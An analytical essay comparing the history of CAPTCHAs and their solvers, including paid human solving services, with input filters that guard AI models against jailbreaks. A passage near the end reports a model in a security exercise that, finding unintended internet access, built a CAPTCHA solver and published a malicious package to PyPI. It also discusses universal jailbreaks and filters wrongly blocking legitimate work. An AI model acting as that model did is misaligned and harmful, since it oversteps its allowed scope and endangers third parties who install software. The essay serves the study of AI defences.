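# What the CAPTCHA arms race predicts about input filtering as a long-term AI defence

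## CAPTCHAs, input filters and the question that links them

A CAPTCHA is an automatic test that a website uses to tell people from programs. The most familiar kind shows a distorted word and asks the visitor to type it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced the term in 2000, and websites have since used the tests to screen visitors before they register accounts, post comments or vote in online polls. An input filter, a newer device, is a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) that checks a request to an AI model before the model answers. AI companies use input filters mainly to keep people from getting help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

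CAPTCHAs and input filters both guard services that almost anyone can reach, and both face opponents who study them. In the more than twenty years that CAPTCHAs have been in use, people have written software that passes them and set up businesses that hire workers to solve them. The filters around today's strongest AI models have been in use for only a few years, and it is not yet clear how much of the CAPTCHA record applies to them. The answer matters because AI companies now rely partly on these filters when they decide to release very capable models.

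### The test and the bargain behind it

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. In 2003 von Ahn, Blum and colleagues used the poll in *CAPTCHA* to show that websites lacked a way to tell people from programs. They also pointed to free email services, where programs were opening thousands of accounts a minute.

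*Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) gives the usual definition of a CAPTCHA as a test that people can solve easily, that a computer can easily generate and grade, and that a computer cannot easily solve. The last two requirements are hard to meet together, since a machine has to produce a puzzle that machines cannot easily solve. Distorted text meets both because the computer starts with the word and then warps the picture of it, so it knows the answer without having to read the picture.

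Nobody can prove that a test has the third property, that every program fails it, because the human brain passes and, on a mechanistic view, is itself a program. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that no attacker can solve some problem, such as factoring a very large number, and then prove that breaking their code would amount to solving it. The formal definition of a CAPTCHA works the same way. At least a share α of people must pass with probability above β, and any program that passes with probability above η must be usable to solve an AI problem that researchers in the field agree is hard. The attacker may know everything about the test, including its code, except the random choices behind each puzzle.

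The test needs a gap between people's pass rate, β, and the best program's, η, and the 2003 paper shows that even a small gap is enough in principle. If the best program passes one time in ten, a site can require two passes in a row and cut the program's chances to one in a hundred. People sometimes fail too, so a site can instead set several rounds and admit anyone who passes enough of them. For a given tolerance of error, the number of rounds needed grows at most in proportion to 1/(β − η)². Suppose people pass 90% of the time. When programs improve from 10% to 80%, the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1, and by that formula the site needs 64 times as many rounds, so visitors would leave long before the gap closed.

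"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" called its proposal a win-win. Either a CAPTCHA holds and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful problem in AI. The hope was that both spammers and security researchers would advance the science. The paper also conceded that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. It treated this as less of a concern because a CAPTCHA has to hold only while a visitor answers it. A program written next year cannot go back and register the accounts that a test blocked today, and the site can switch to another puzzle in the meantime. Encryption, by contrast, may have to protect a secret for decades.

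Twenty-three years later, how well AI solves CAPTCHAs depends on the puzzle. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) reports on a study of a solver that improves with use and answers 85.4% of challenges correctly across 16 types. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), published a month earlier, describes how one of Anthropic's most powerful models went over the same simple shape-matching puzzle until time ran out.

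### Where an input filter sits

The distance between the model and its filters is easy to overlook from outside, because a user sees only one chat window. Developers do train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. Around it they place separate classifiers, which have no other job. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one on each side of the model, so that a conversation runs in this order:

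request → input filter → model → output filter → user

The input filter checks the request first. If it flags the request, the model does not answer. Otherwise, the model starts writing and the output filter checks the text, often while the model is still producing it. The output filter can therefore catch a dangerous answer even when the request looked harmless.

The two checks have begun to merge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced Anthropic's separate filters with an exchange classifier, which first reads the request alone and then reads it together with the answer as the answer is generated. Reading both helps because some answers look harmless without the question. In this design the input check is the first step of a longer check, and evidence from 2026 about "input filters" often concerns such a combination.

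Systems also differ in what they do with a flagged request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the announcement of a model released that June, explains that a flagged request to Fable 5 goes to an older, less capable model and that the user is notified. For most people this is much milder than a refusal. The word "blocked" can therefore be misleading, because the user may still get an answer, though not from the model the company is worried about.

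According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, developers have put the most effort into safeguards against bioweapons and offensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's filters at launch covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. The concern about hacking is no longer speculative, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. This means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

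Biology is harder to filter because legitimate and harmful work look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers began by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that receives only a request about the venom has little basis for distinguishing a pharmacologist from a poisoner.

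All of this applies only where the developer runs the model, so that an input filter can protect the service as a CAPTCHA protects a website. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines without the developer's filters.

### Jailbreaks, adaptive attackers and false positives

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some are very simple, such as Anthropic's example of typing a request in uNuSuAl capitals, which changes nothing for a human reader but can confuse a model. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most of the harmful questions in a field. Developers fear this kind most because an attacker can reuse it throughout a long project instead of finding a new trick for each step.

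An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes method in response. A mild example is Xrumer, a program that posts advertisements on message boards and could pass the CAPTCHAs of several popular forum packages. The makers of those packages changed their tests, Xrumer's author wrote new solvers, and the makers changed the tests again. Motoyama and colleagues confirmed this by buying a copy of Xrumer and trying it on successive versions of the packages. A good score against a fixed list of old attacks is therefore rather weak evidence that a defence works, because the list contains no attacks that anyone invented after seeing the defence in action.

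A false positive is a legitimate user or request that a defence wrongly stops, and a false negative is a harmful request that gets through. Fable 5's filter produced a false positive in the week of the model's release, when a journalist asked "What is protein?" and the filter handed the question to the older model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question soon went through normally. Rob Patro, a computational biologist who maintains a widely used program for analysing gene activity, lost more time. He wanted to rewrite the program in another programming language, and Patro (2026) writes in *Fable is not a useful model* that he prepared a detailed plan for the job, which the filter rejected at once.

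### What the two defences have in common

CAPTCHAs and input filters both have to judge every visitor or request immediately, without human review. Cost is a constraint from the start because the operator pays to check all the traffic, not just the few attacks in it. A website can generate and mark a CAPTCHA for almost nothing, but filters were more expensive at first. The 2025 version of Anthropic's classifiers added nearly a quarter to the computation needed to run the model, and Cunningham and colleagues say that this overhead, together with the rate of refusals, made the classifiers less practical to deploy.

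CAPTCHAs and filters also have to avoid putting off honest users. Motoyama and colleagues quote an earlier finding that even fairly simple challenges can drive away a substantial number of potential customers. Filters annoy people less often, but how often depends heavily on which requests the developer chooses to flag. Cunningham and colleagues' system, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or about one exchange in 2,000. Fable 5 launched with filters that also covered hacking and nearly all of biology, and Anthropic said they affected just under 5% of sessions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a session can hold many exchanges, but much of the difference comes from Anthropic's choice to include a margin of requests that were very likely benign. When it redrew the filters' boundary in August, its tests showed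 about 85% fewer biology requests going to the weaker model.

A CAPTCHA designer faces much the same choice when deciding how far to distort a word, because more distortion stops more people as well as more programs. The operator of a CAPTCHA or an input filter can't find the right setting by looking at attacks alone, since a strict setting also stops legitimate users.

Finally, attackers can try again. Someone who fails a CAPTCHA gets another, and someone whose request trips a filter can reword it. But defenders can track repeated failures. In 2010, many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven failed attempts, and Anthropic has proposed watching for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers. Both defences are much weaker without such tracking, which is one reason why measuring a CAPTCHA or a filter on its own can overstate or understate the protection it gives.

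CAPTCHAs and input filters check different things, which limits the lessons that can be drawn from comparing them. A CAPTCHA tests whether a visitor is human, regardless of what they want, while a basic input filter checks what is being requested without any information about who is asking.

### Two predictions

On the most pessimistic reading, the CAPTCHA record suggests that input filters will stop working as barriers, as CAPTCHAs did. Attackers will find general methods of getting past them, those methods will become cheap and easy to obtain, and each repair will last less time than the one before. Filters might stay in place for years after that, as CAPTCHAs have, even though they stop only careless attackers and annoy everyone else. If this is right, we should see universal jailbreaks take less effort to find with each generation of filters, and developers increasingly reserve dangerous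 capabilities for users whose identity or purpose they have checked.

The weak prediction is that filters will survive as a way to make attacks more expensive, useful only with other defences behind them. It rests on a different reading of the same history, in which Motoyama and colleagues valued a CAPTCHA by how much it added to an attacker's expenses. Solving services in 2010 charged as little as $1 per thousand answers, or a tenth of a cent per test. Even that was enough to make a scheme unprofitable if it earned less per account.

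Developers already talk about filters in these terms. Anthropic considers it "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks" and aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that the company can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI describes training its Astra model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, alongside monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity and further protections against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this layering defence-in-depth and says it is meant to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such combinations are increasingly common but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

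Both predictions would prove too pessimistic if filters kept stopping determined attackers with little help from accounts, monitoring or identity checks. The weak prediction is also hard to test, because the extra effort it predicts for attackers could be anything from a minute's rewording to months of expert work, and the same effort does not deter everyone equally. A spammer has to get through thousands of times and earns very little each time. Someone planning a serious attack may need only one working jailbreak, and may be willing to spend weeks looking for it.

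## How software learned to pass CAPTCHAs

Programs have been passing CAPTCHAs for almost as long as websites have used them. Early programs could each read one style of distorted text, so a website could defeat them by changing the style. Later programs recognised objects in photographs, but only the kinds they had been trained on. Since about 2025, general AI models have been able to attempt puzzles that nobody prepared them for, so a website gains much less by changing the puzzle.

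### Cutting words into letters

Early solvers read a distorted word by cleaning up the image, cutting it into single characters, and then recognising each one. Recognising the characters turned out to be easier than separating them. In 2005 Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft tested people and neural networks on single distorted characters. The networks did as well as people or better under every kind of distortion then in common use.

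Designers therefore concentrated on making words hard to cut up. They pushed letters together until they touched, or drew arcs across them that looked like parts of letters. People separate and recognise letters at the same time, almost without noticing, but a program can't be sure where a letter ends until it has identified the letter, and can't easily identify it until it has cut it out. For instance, an "r" touching an "n" can pass for an "m".

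Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik published one of the first breaks in 2003, the same year von Ahn and colleagues published their formal definition. Mori and Malik's program correctly read 92% of images from EZ-Gimpy, a CAPTCHA on Yahoo's sign-up pages that showed one English word against a cluttered background. EZ-Gimpy took its words from a list of 561, so a few recognisable letters were often enough to identify the right one, and the program did not need to separate the letters cleanly. The program succeeded 33% of the time on Gimpy, a harder version that overlaid several words and required users to identify three of them.

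Microsoft's CAPTCHA avoided that weakness by showing eight random characters with arcs around and across them. Microsoft wanted programs to succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts. In 2008 Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad showed that fairly simple rules could separate the characters from the arcs. Their program correctly split 92% of the images into single characters, taking about 80 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer. If a program then recognised each character with 95% accuracy, the whole attack would succeed with probability 0.92 × 0.95⁸, or about 61%, which is some 6,000 times Microsoft's target.

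Elie Bursztein and colleagues tried the same general approach on 15 websites' CAPTCHAs in 2011 and broke 13 of them. They counted a CAPTCHA as broken if their program solved at least 1% of the images, since an attacker with many computers can make enough attempts to succeed even at that rate. The program solved none of the images from the other two, Google's own CAPTCHA and reCAPTCHA, a service Google had bought in 2009. Both relied on crowding the letters together.

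Three years later Bursztein and another group of colleagues got rid of the separate cutting step. Their program considered many possible cuts, scored how much each piece looked like a character, and chose the cuts that gave the best reading of the whole image. It worked on every CAPTCHA design they tried, solving about 22% of reCAPTCHA's images, and nobody had to write new cutting rules for each design. This was the first sign that attackers might not always need a person to study each new design.

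The clearest break of distorted-text CAPTCHAs came from Google. Its engineers had built a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs for Google's maps. The network took in a whole image and produced the full sequence of characters, without first cutting the image into separate characters. When Google tried the same method on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text in 2014, the method read 99.8% of the images correctly. Von Ahn and colleagues had argued that breaking a CAPTCHA would also solve a useful problem. Google did this in reverse, solving a useful problem for its own reasons and breaking its CAPTCHA as a side effect.

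### When changing the puzzle still worked

During these years a published break did not usually make a CAPTCHA permanently useless, because the website could change it. For example, version 5.0 of Xrumer, the spamming program that Motoyama and colleagues tested, came out in October 2008 and could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of four major forum packages, phpBB, vBulletin, Invision Power Board and Simple Machines Forum. The makers of phpBB and vBulletin soon released new versions that Xrumer could not solve. By 2010 Simple Machines Forum was the only major package whose standard CAPTCHA Xrumer could still solve.

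In 2009 Xrumer's author also connected the program to businesses that hired people to solve CAPTCHAs. Motoyama and colleagues took this as a sign that further work on the software could no longer satisfy customers.

They also tested reCaptchaOCR, a solver that the security researcher Jonathan Wilkins had written specifically for reCAPTCHA. It solved 30% of the reCAPTCHA images from 2008 but only 18% of those from 2009, while people solved 75–90%. It took 105 seconds per image with its original settings, but could run in 12 seconds with little loss of accuracy. After Wilkins made the solver public, reCAPTCHA changed its images again and the solver stopped working.

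In both cases the website had the easier job. Forum software developers could add a new distortion and send it to every site in the next update, while the attacker had to work out what had changed, write new code and test it. The attacker also could not prepare, because the next distortion did not exist yet.

### From photographs to a general solver

As text CAPTCHAs became less reliable, Google moved reCAPTCHA to photographs. A visitor might see a grid of nine pictures and be asked to click every one that contains a bus. A solver identifies the target object from the instruction, decides whether each picture contains it, clicks the matches and submits the answer. In some versions, new pictures replace the clicked ones, and the solver must continue until no matches remain.

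In 2016 Suphannee Sivakorn, Iasonas Polakis and Angelos Keromytis used existing commercial image-recognition services to label each photograph in a CAPTCHA with descriptive words, then compared those words with the challenge's instruction. Their system solved 70.78% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges, at about 19 seconds each, and 83.5% of Facebook's.

Andreas Plesner and colleagues got much further in 2024 by training an image classifier on about 14,000 reCAPTCHA pictures of 13 kinds of object. Their solver eventually passed every session. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, point out two limits on that result. First, the solver needed help to look like an ordinary visitor, including real browsing history and humanlike mouse movements. Without simulated mouse movement, the median number of challenges it had to solve rose from 2 to 13. Second, it could not recognise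 boats, taxis or tractors and skipped any puzzle that asked for them, so a website could have stopped it, at least for a while, by using those puzzles more often.

Halligan, a solver from 2025, works on a wider range of puzzles. It uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Teoh, Lin and colleagues explain in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* that Halligan treats every visual CAPTCHA as a search. The model turns the instruction into a goal and the picture into a set of possible actions, then looks for the action that best meets the goal. In a slider puzzle, for example, the possible actions are the slider's positions, and the goal is for the piece to fill the gap. In a photo grid, the possible actions are the selections of pictures. The same method works for both puzzles without training the model on either.

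Halligan solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges of 26 types. Teoh and colleagues then connected it for 30 days to services that normally pass challenges from live websites to human workers, and it solved 70.6% of those previously unseen puzzles. Halligan relied on a commercial model that charges for each use, so each challenge cost about $0.024, about 24 times the lowest price of a human answer in 2010. Noise in the picture or advertisements around it cut Halligan's success rate by 15 to 50 percentage points.

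Even so, a website gains less from a new puzzle against a solver of this kind. When phpBB changed its CAPTCHA, it made code written for the old one useless, but a general model contains no such code. The website now has to find a task that the model can't do but that nearly everyone finds easy, including people who have poor eyesight or don't read English well. The makers of general models are trying to make them capable of such tasks, for reasons unrelated to CAPTCHAs. The next model may therefore be able to solve the new puzzle, and the attacker only has to switch to it.

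### Free models and repeated attempts

In September 2026, two studies dealt with most of the remaining obstacles to general solvers. Sivakorn returned to the subject ten years after the 2016 attack to see whether free models could replace paid ones. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used two small models that anyone can download, running them on a consumer laptop without a dedicated graphics card. Neither model had been trained on CAPTCHAs.

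The solver needed two models because reCAPTCHA uses two layouts. One shows nine separate pictures, and the solver classifies each one separately. The other divides a single photograph into sixteen squares, so the solver has to find the object and every square it touches. On 1,000 challenges that a person had already answered, the models fully solved 58% of the nine-picture challenges and 43.5% of the sixteen-square ones.

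Sivakorn and Gottlieb then tested the solver in 500 live sessions on demonstration pages and real login pages. Each session started in a fresh browser without a Google account, so the solver could not benefit from a user's good reputation. Google's service let the solver continue after failing individual challenges, and the pair allowed it up to 20 attempts per session. It passed 463 sessions, or 92.6%, and half of the successful sessions took less than a minute.

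A short formula shows how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose that a solver passes each challenge with probability *p*, and that a single pass is enough. The chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that it gets through within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.58 and *k* = 3, this comes to 1 − 0.42³, so a solver that fails 42% of challenges would pass the test 92.6% of the time. The result equals the measured session rate only by coincidence, because the live sessions allowed many more than three attempts and two-thirds of the challenges had the harder sixteen-square layout.

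The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that the website does not respond to failures. The study's data show that these assumptions are too favourable to the solver. With *p* = 0.435 and 20 attempts, the formula gives about one failure in 90,000 sessions, but the solver failed in 37 of 500. Successful sessions also needed 4.8 challenges on average, about twice as many as expected if a single pass were enough. reCAPTCHA often requires several correct answers, and it keeps sending challenges to visitors it rates as suspicious.

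Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute the failed sessions to this suspicion rather than to mistakes about the pictures, but mistakes probably contributed too. The solver passed 99.5% of sessions that contained only nine-picture grids, compared with about 86% of those in which at least half the challenges used the sixteen-square layout. The 58% and 43.5% figures are a little harsh because they count an answer as wrong if any square is wrong, while the live service sometimes accepts such answers.

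*CAPTCHAARENA* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether failures tend to repeat. The researchers trained a small AI model on interactive CAPTCHAs and let it try each test puzzle five times. An early version of the model succeeded on 70.5% of individual attempts. If its failures had been independent, it would have solved 99.8% of the puzzles at least once in five attempts. It solved 86.0%, because it found some puzzles easy and failed others almost every time. A website normally shows a new puzzle after a failure, which helps the solver, but it can instead keep showing the kind that the solver can't do. Similarly, ten rewordings of one jailbreak request to an AI model are unlikely to amount to ten independent chances of getting past an input filter.

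Sivakorn and Gottlieb also tested how much skill an attacker needs. They wrote plain-English instructions for a commercial AI assistant and gave it saved challenges to solve. It got 95.5% of the nine-picture grids right and 50.5% of the sixteen-square grids. It was slow, however, averaging 38 seconds for the first layout and 84 for the second. A live reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes, and in a small live trial all the assistant's failures came from running out of time. It chose the right pictures every time the researchers checked.

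### A solver that learns from its own answers

The other September study examined what happens when a website takes countermeasures against solvers. Salman and Bicakci's solver combines a small, fast image classifier, released by Plesner and colleagues, with a slower vision-language model. Each picture goes to the classifier first, and then to the vision-language model if the classifier's confidence is low or the puzzle asks for an object it can't recognise. Only 30% of the pictures in their test set needed the second step, so the combined solver was about three times as fast as the vision-language model alone. It was also more accurate.

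Each answer from the slower model can then serve as a training example for the faster one. The classifier had never seen a taxi, but after training on ten pictures, about as many as two puzzles provide, it recognised 96% of the taxis in a small test set. Boats were harder because they vary much more in appearance. After training on all six available pictures, the classifier found only about half of them. Learning a new object also made its performance on the old ones somewhat worse, by about 7 percentage points when it learned taxis from five pictures and about 17 when it learned boats.

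Salman and Bicakci then tested how a website might defend itself against this solver. They assumed that the website knows which classifier the solver uses and alters its pictures in ways too small to bother a person but enough to cause the classifier to make mistakes. These changes cut the classifier's accuracy from 83% to zero, but the vision-language model's accuracy fell only from about 79% to 75%. The model could therefore keep labelling the altered pictures, and the classifier could learn from those labels.

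The researchers repeated this for 12 rounds, each representing a month. In every round, the website designed new changes to the pictures to fool its own copy of the retrained classifier, and the solver trained again on the pictures that had fooled it. Its average accuracy recovered to between 60% and 64% each time. Labels from a cheap model that was right about 70% of the time protected the solver as well as perfect labels did. The labelling mistakes made the solver differ from the website's copy, so changes designed to fool the copy worked less well on the solver.

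This is a bad result for websites, though the classifier recovered only partially. It regained about three-quarters of its original accuracy, and in a separate test the retraining lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 83% to about 73%. More importantly, the hypothetical website never tried to mislead the vision-language model, because it did not know that the solver had one. A real company that guessed the solver had one could try to mislead both models, and the study doesn't show what would happen then.

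In a live test, the full solver passed all 100 sessions on Google's public demonstration page. It solved 88% of the puzzles on the first attempt and took a median of 35 seconds per session. A demonstration page has nothing to protect, so the result is weak evidence of how the solver would perform on websites that monitor visitors more closely.

The biggest change since Xrumer is that a repair might not last as long. If the makers of phpBB changed a CAPTCHA, a person had to write a new solver. Here the solver regained much of its accuracy after training on about 1,800 altered pictures, roughly 200 puzzles' worth, and no human had to label them. This supports the pessimistic prediction that each repair will last less time than the one before, at least for image-recognition puzzles.

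### Where AI agents still fail

Other research from the same year makes CAPTCHAs look much stronger. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents in June. An agent here is a model that operates a web page by itself, looking at screenshots and deciding where to click, drag or type. The test, short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification", contains ten kinds of puzzle, from typing distorted text to putting scrambled tiles back in order. The table gives the success rates of the five leading models.

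| Model | Clean page | Distracting page | Harder puzzles | Actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

These models read distorted text easily, and four of them made no mistakes. Clicking small icons in a given order was much harder, and even Opus 4.6 succeeded only 55.5% of the time on a clean page. Song and colleagues made harder versions of only five of the ten kinds of puzzle, so comparing scores on those with scores on all ten understates the drop. On the same five kinds, Opus 4.6 scored almost 98% on the normal versions and 62% on the harder ones. Making a puzzle harder can evidently still lower a general model's score.

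The last column adds a check on how the agent reached its answer. To pass, the agent must also drag the slider plausibly or click near the centre of its target, and every change on the page must result from a legal move. Opus 4.6 solved 23.8% of puzzles with this check, compared with 88% of the same kinds of puzzle without it. Real websites also look at how a visitor behaves, but Song and colleagues did not try to reproduce any company's system. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

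One of those newer models, Mythos 5, is the one Schneier described running out of time on a shape-matching puzzle. Anthropic had given the model, which has strong hacking skills, a security exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left the connection open. The model set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, which required an account.

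*Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026), a detailed account in Ukrainian, reports that the model got past the CAPTCHA on the sign-up page. The model spent about 95 pages of the 1,022-page transcript building its own solver. It then got past a slider puzzle on another site while trying to obtain a phone number, and later ran into CAPTCHAs again. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026), a less detailed account, reported that the test had stumped the model, and many readers probably took this to mean that the CAPTCHA had kept it out.

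By then the model's main problem was the time limit rather than the pictures. When a visitor passes a CAPTCHA, the service issues a short-lived token, which the website checks when the visitor submits the form. The model took so long to submit the form after solving the puzzle that its token expired. After about 150 pages, it worked out that it had to be quicker. The CAPTCHA only delayed the model. Anthropic confirms that it registered an account and published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed.

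The evidence about newer models is thin. Schneier mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs.

### How both sets of results can be true

The results differ partly because they count different things. The 92.6% figure for free models is the share of sessions passed, and a solver could fail repeatedly within a session and still pass. The HLL figures are for individual puzzles. The free models got only about half of their individual puzzles exactly right, which is worse than several of the agents that Song and colleagues called brittle.

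The solvers also had different tasks. Sivakorn and Gottlieb wrote ordinary software to find the puzzle on the page, click the pictures and submit the answer, and used AI only for recognition. An agent has to do all of it. This made a large difference for the small model that Zhang and colleagues started from. Before training, it solved 57% of the puzzles in four types that submit automatically once the visitor has acted. On the 16 types that require pressing a button at the end, it never solved more than 0.5%. It was often capable of solving the puzzle but did not complete the procedure. Larger versions of the same model did no better.

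Training largely fixed this. Practice on 12,000 example puzzles, and some further training by trial and error, raised the model's overall success rate from 11.4% to 71.7%, slightly ahead of the three commercial models in the comparison, which scored between 49% and 69%. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on puzzles modelled on those of 2,095 real websites, where a small model with CAPTCHA training beat every commercial model tested. So a famous model may fail a CAPTCHA only because nobody has trained it for the task.

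How well software does also depends on the puzzle. reCAPTCHA's photo grids have been in use for years, draw on a short list of mostly street objects, and have large public collections of examples. Odd-animal-out games and icon sequences are newer and more varied. An attacker who wants to register accounts on a particular website needs to solve only that website's puzzle, and can use whichever solver works best on it. The strongest solver is therefore a better guide for the website's defender than the average agent, which is more useful for estimating how often an AI assistant will get stuck while booking a flight for its user.

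None of these explanations applies to the check on an agent's actions, which even the best model failed more than half the time. Passing that check requires more than a correct answer. Websites have increasingly moved in the same direction, by judging how visitors behave and what is known about them.

### People against programs

A CAPTCHA works only if people do better at it than programs. In 2023, Andrew Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with published attacks. With distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the design, while programs took less than a second and reached 99.8%. The results were closer for reCAPTCHA's photo grids, where people took 15 to 26 seconds and were right 81% of the time, while the best published program took 17.5 seconds and was right 85% of the time. On the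 picture puzzles of hCaptcha, a rival service, people were right 71% to 81% of the time and a program 98%.

The comparison somewhat favours the programs, because their figures come from separate papers, which sometimes used older versions of the puzzles, and because researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work. But the programs don't need a large lead. Once they are as good as people, extra rounds of testing don't help and can remove more people than programs.

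People still have an advantage on some puzzles. On Zhang and colleagues' 4,000 test puzzles, two human testers scored 94.1% and the trained model scored 71.7%. By von Ahn and colleagues' formula, a gap that size requires nearly 13 times as many rounds as a gap of 80 percentage points. Four of the 20 puzzle types accounted for three-fifths of the difference between the testers and an earlier version of the model. A website could use only those four types, but it would then be relying on nobody training a model to solve them.

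## Hired people who solve CAPTCHAs

When people are still better than programs at solving a puzzle, an attacker can hire people to solve it. The CAPTCHA still works as its designers intended, because it checks only whether a person is solving the puzzle. That person may live on another continent and never have heard of the website.

Hired labour also undermines von Ahn and colleagues' idea that breaking a CAPTCHA means solving a hard AI problem. A program that forwards the picture to a worker and enters the reply passes as often as the worker does, without using any AI.

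### From the attacker to a worker and back

Motoyama and colleagues found evidence of the trade as early as September 2006, when a blog post discussed an advertisement for a full-time CAPTCHA solver that drew bids of about one cent per puzzle. By 2010 the business had separate companies for customers and workers, and the researchers described how a CAPTCHA moved between them.

In one example, a customer used GYC Automator, a program that opens accounts in bulk. When it tried to register a Gmail account, Google showed it a CAPTCHA. The program sent the picture to DeCaptcher, a retail service that charged $2 per thousand answers. DeCaptcher passed it to PixProfit, a partner site that recruited workers and paid them $1 per thousand. A worker there typed in the characters. The answer went back through both companies to the program, which entered it on Google's page and got the account. DeCaptcher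 typically took 17 seconds to return an answer.

Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about computer crime, described the job at KolotiBablo, which supplied workers to a retail service called Antigate. Workers heard a beep when each puzzle arrived and had to answer it in under ten seconds. A worker who solved six puzzles a minute for eight hours would finish 2,880 and earn between $1 and $2.88.

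Readers of the article suggested countermeasures, and Stefan Savage, who co-wrote the 2010 study, explained in the comments why they don't work. A shorter time limit fails because sending a picture from California to China and back adds only about 0.2 seconds, far less than the normal variation in how long honest visitors take. Blocking the workers' internet addresses fails because only the customer's program connects to the website, and it can use a different address for every account.

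Savage also doubted a popular story that spammers get CAPTCHAs solved for free by showing them to visitors of pornographic sites. This had happened, but answers sold for only a tenth of a cent each, so a site with enough visitors could make more money by selling its traffic.

### Quality, capacity and pay

Motoyama and colleagues bought answers from eight services over about five months, normally sending each service one CAPTCHA every five minutes. Seven of the services answered 86% to 89% correctly, and the eighth about 80%. Half of the answers arrived within 14 seconds and three-quarters within 20. The accuracy figures are a little rough because the researchers had no answer key and treated the most common answer as correct. When they checked about a thousand pictures by hand, the most common answer was wrong about 8% of the time.

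"Re: CAPTCHAs" estimated that the industry could solve around a million CAPTCHAs a day. That looks cautious, because Antigate alone solved at least 27 per second in a capacity test, which would be more than two million a day if it could keep up that rate.

Pay fell quickly as employers moved their recruiting from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam, where they found cheaper workers. Advertisements offered as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007, about $1.50 by mid-2008 and $1 by mid-2009. By 2010, $0.75 was common and some workers earned only $0.50. KolotiBablo published the earnings of its 100 best-paid workers, who averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009. A month later, after a change to the bonus scheme, the average was $47.

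To find out where the workers were, the researchers sent the services a CAPTCHA that asked for the current time, written in one of 14 languages. Most workers copied out the question instead of answering it. Of the 1,583 who gave a recognisable time, 78% were in China's time zone.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote numbers as words in 21 languages and asked the workers for the digits, so "one two three" in a given language had to become 123. With English words, accuracy fell to between 38% and 62% at five of the six services still operating. Workers can read distorted letters if they know the alphabet, but this test required some knowledge of English, which fewer of them had. A website could use the same test, but it would turn away honest visitors who don't know the language.

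### A new puzzle on sale in 40 days

On 8 December 2009 Microsoft introduced a CAPTCHA called Asirra on one of its websites. Asirra shows twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asks the visitor to pick out the cats. It was a sensible choice against software, because no solver for distorted text could be adapted to it and a random guess has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of being right.

On 17 January 2010, 40 days later, DeCaptcher began selling Asirra answers at $4 per thousand, twice its usual price. Motoyama and colleagues received 1,494 responses from the new service, and 46.5% were correct. The median response took 39 seconds. This performance is much worse than DeCaptcher's record on text CAPTCHAs, but good enough for a customer who can try again.

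Some workers could also learn an unfamiliar puzzle. Before the product appeared, the researchers had started sending all the services their own version of Asirra, with instructions in four languages. Most services almost always failed, but workers at ImageToText, which charged $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs, averaged 39.9% correct over 12 days and improved as they went.

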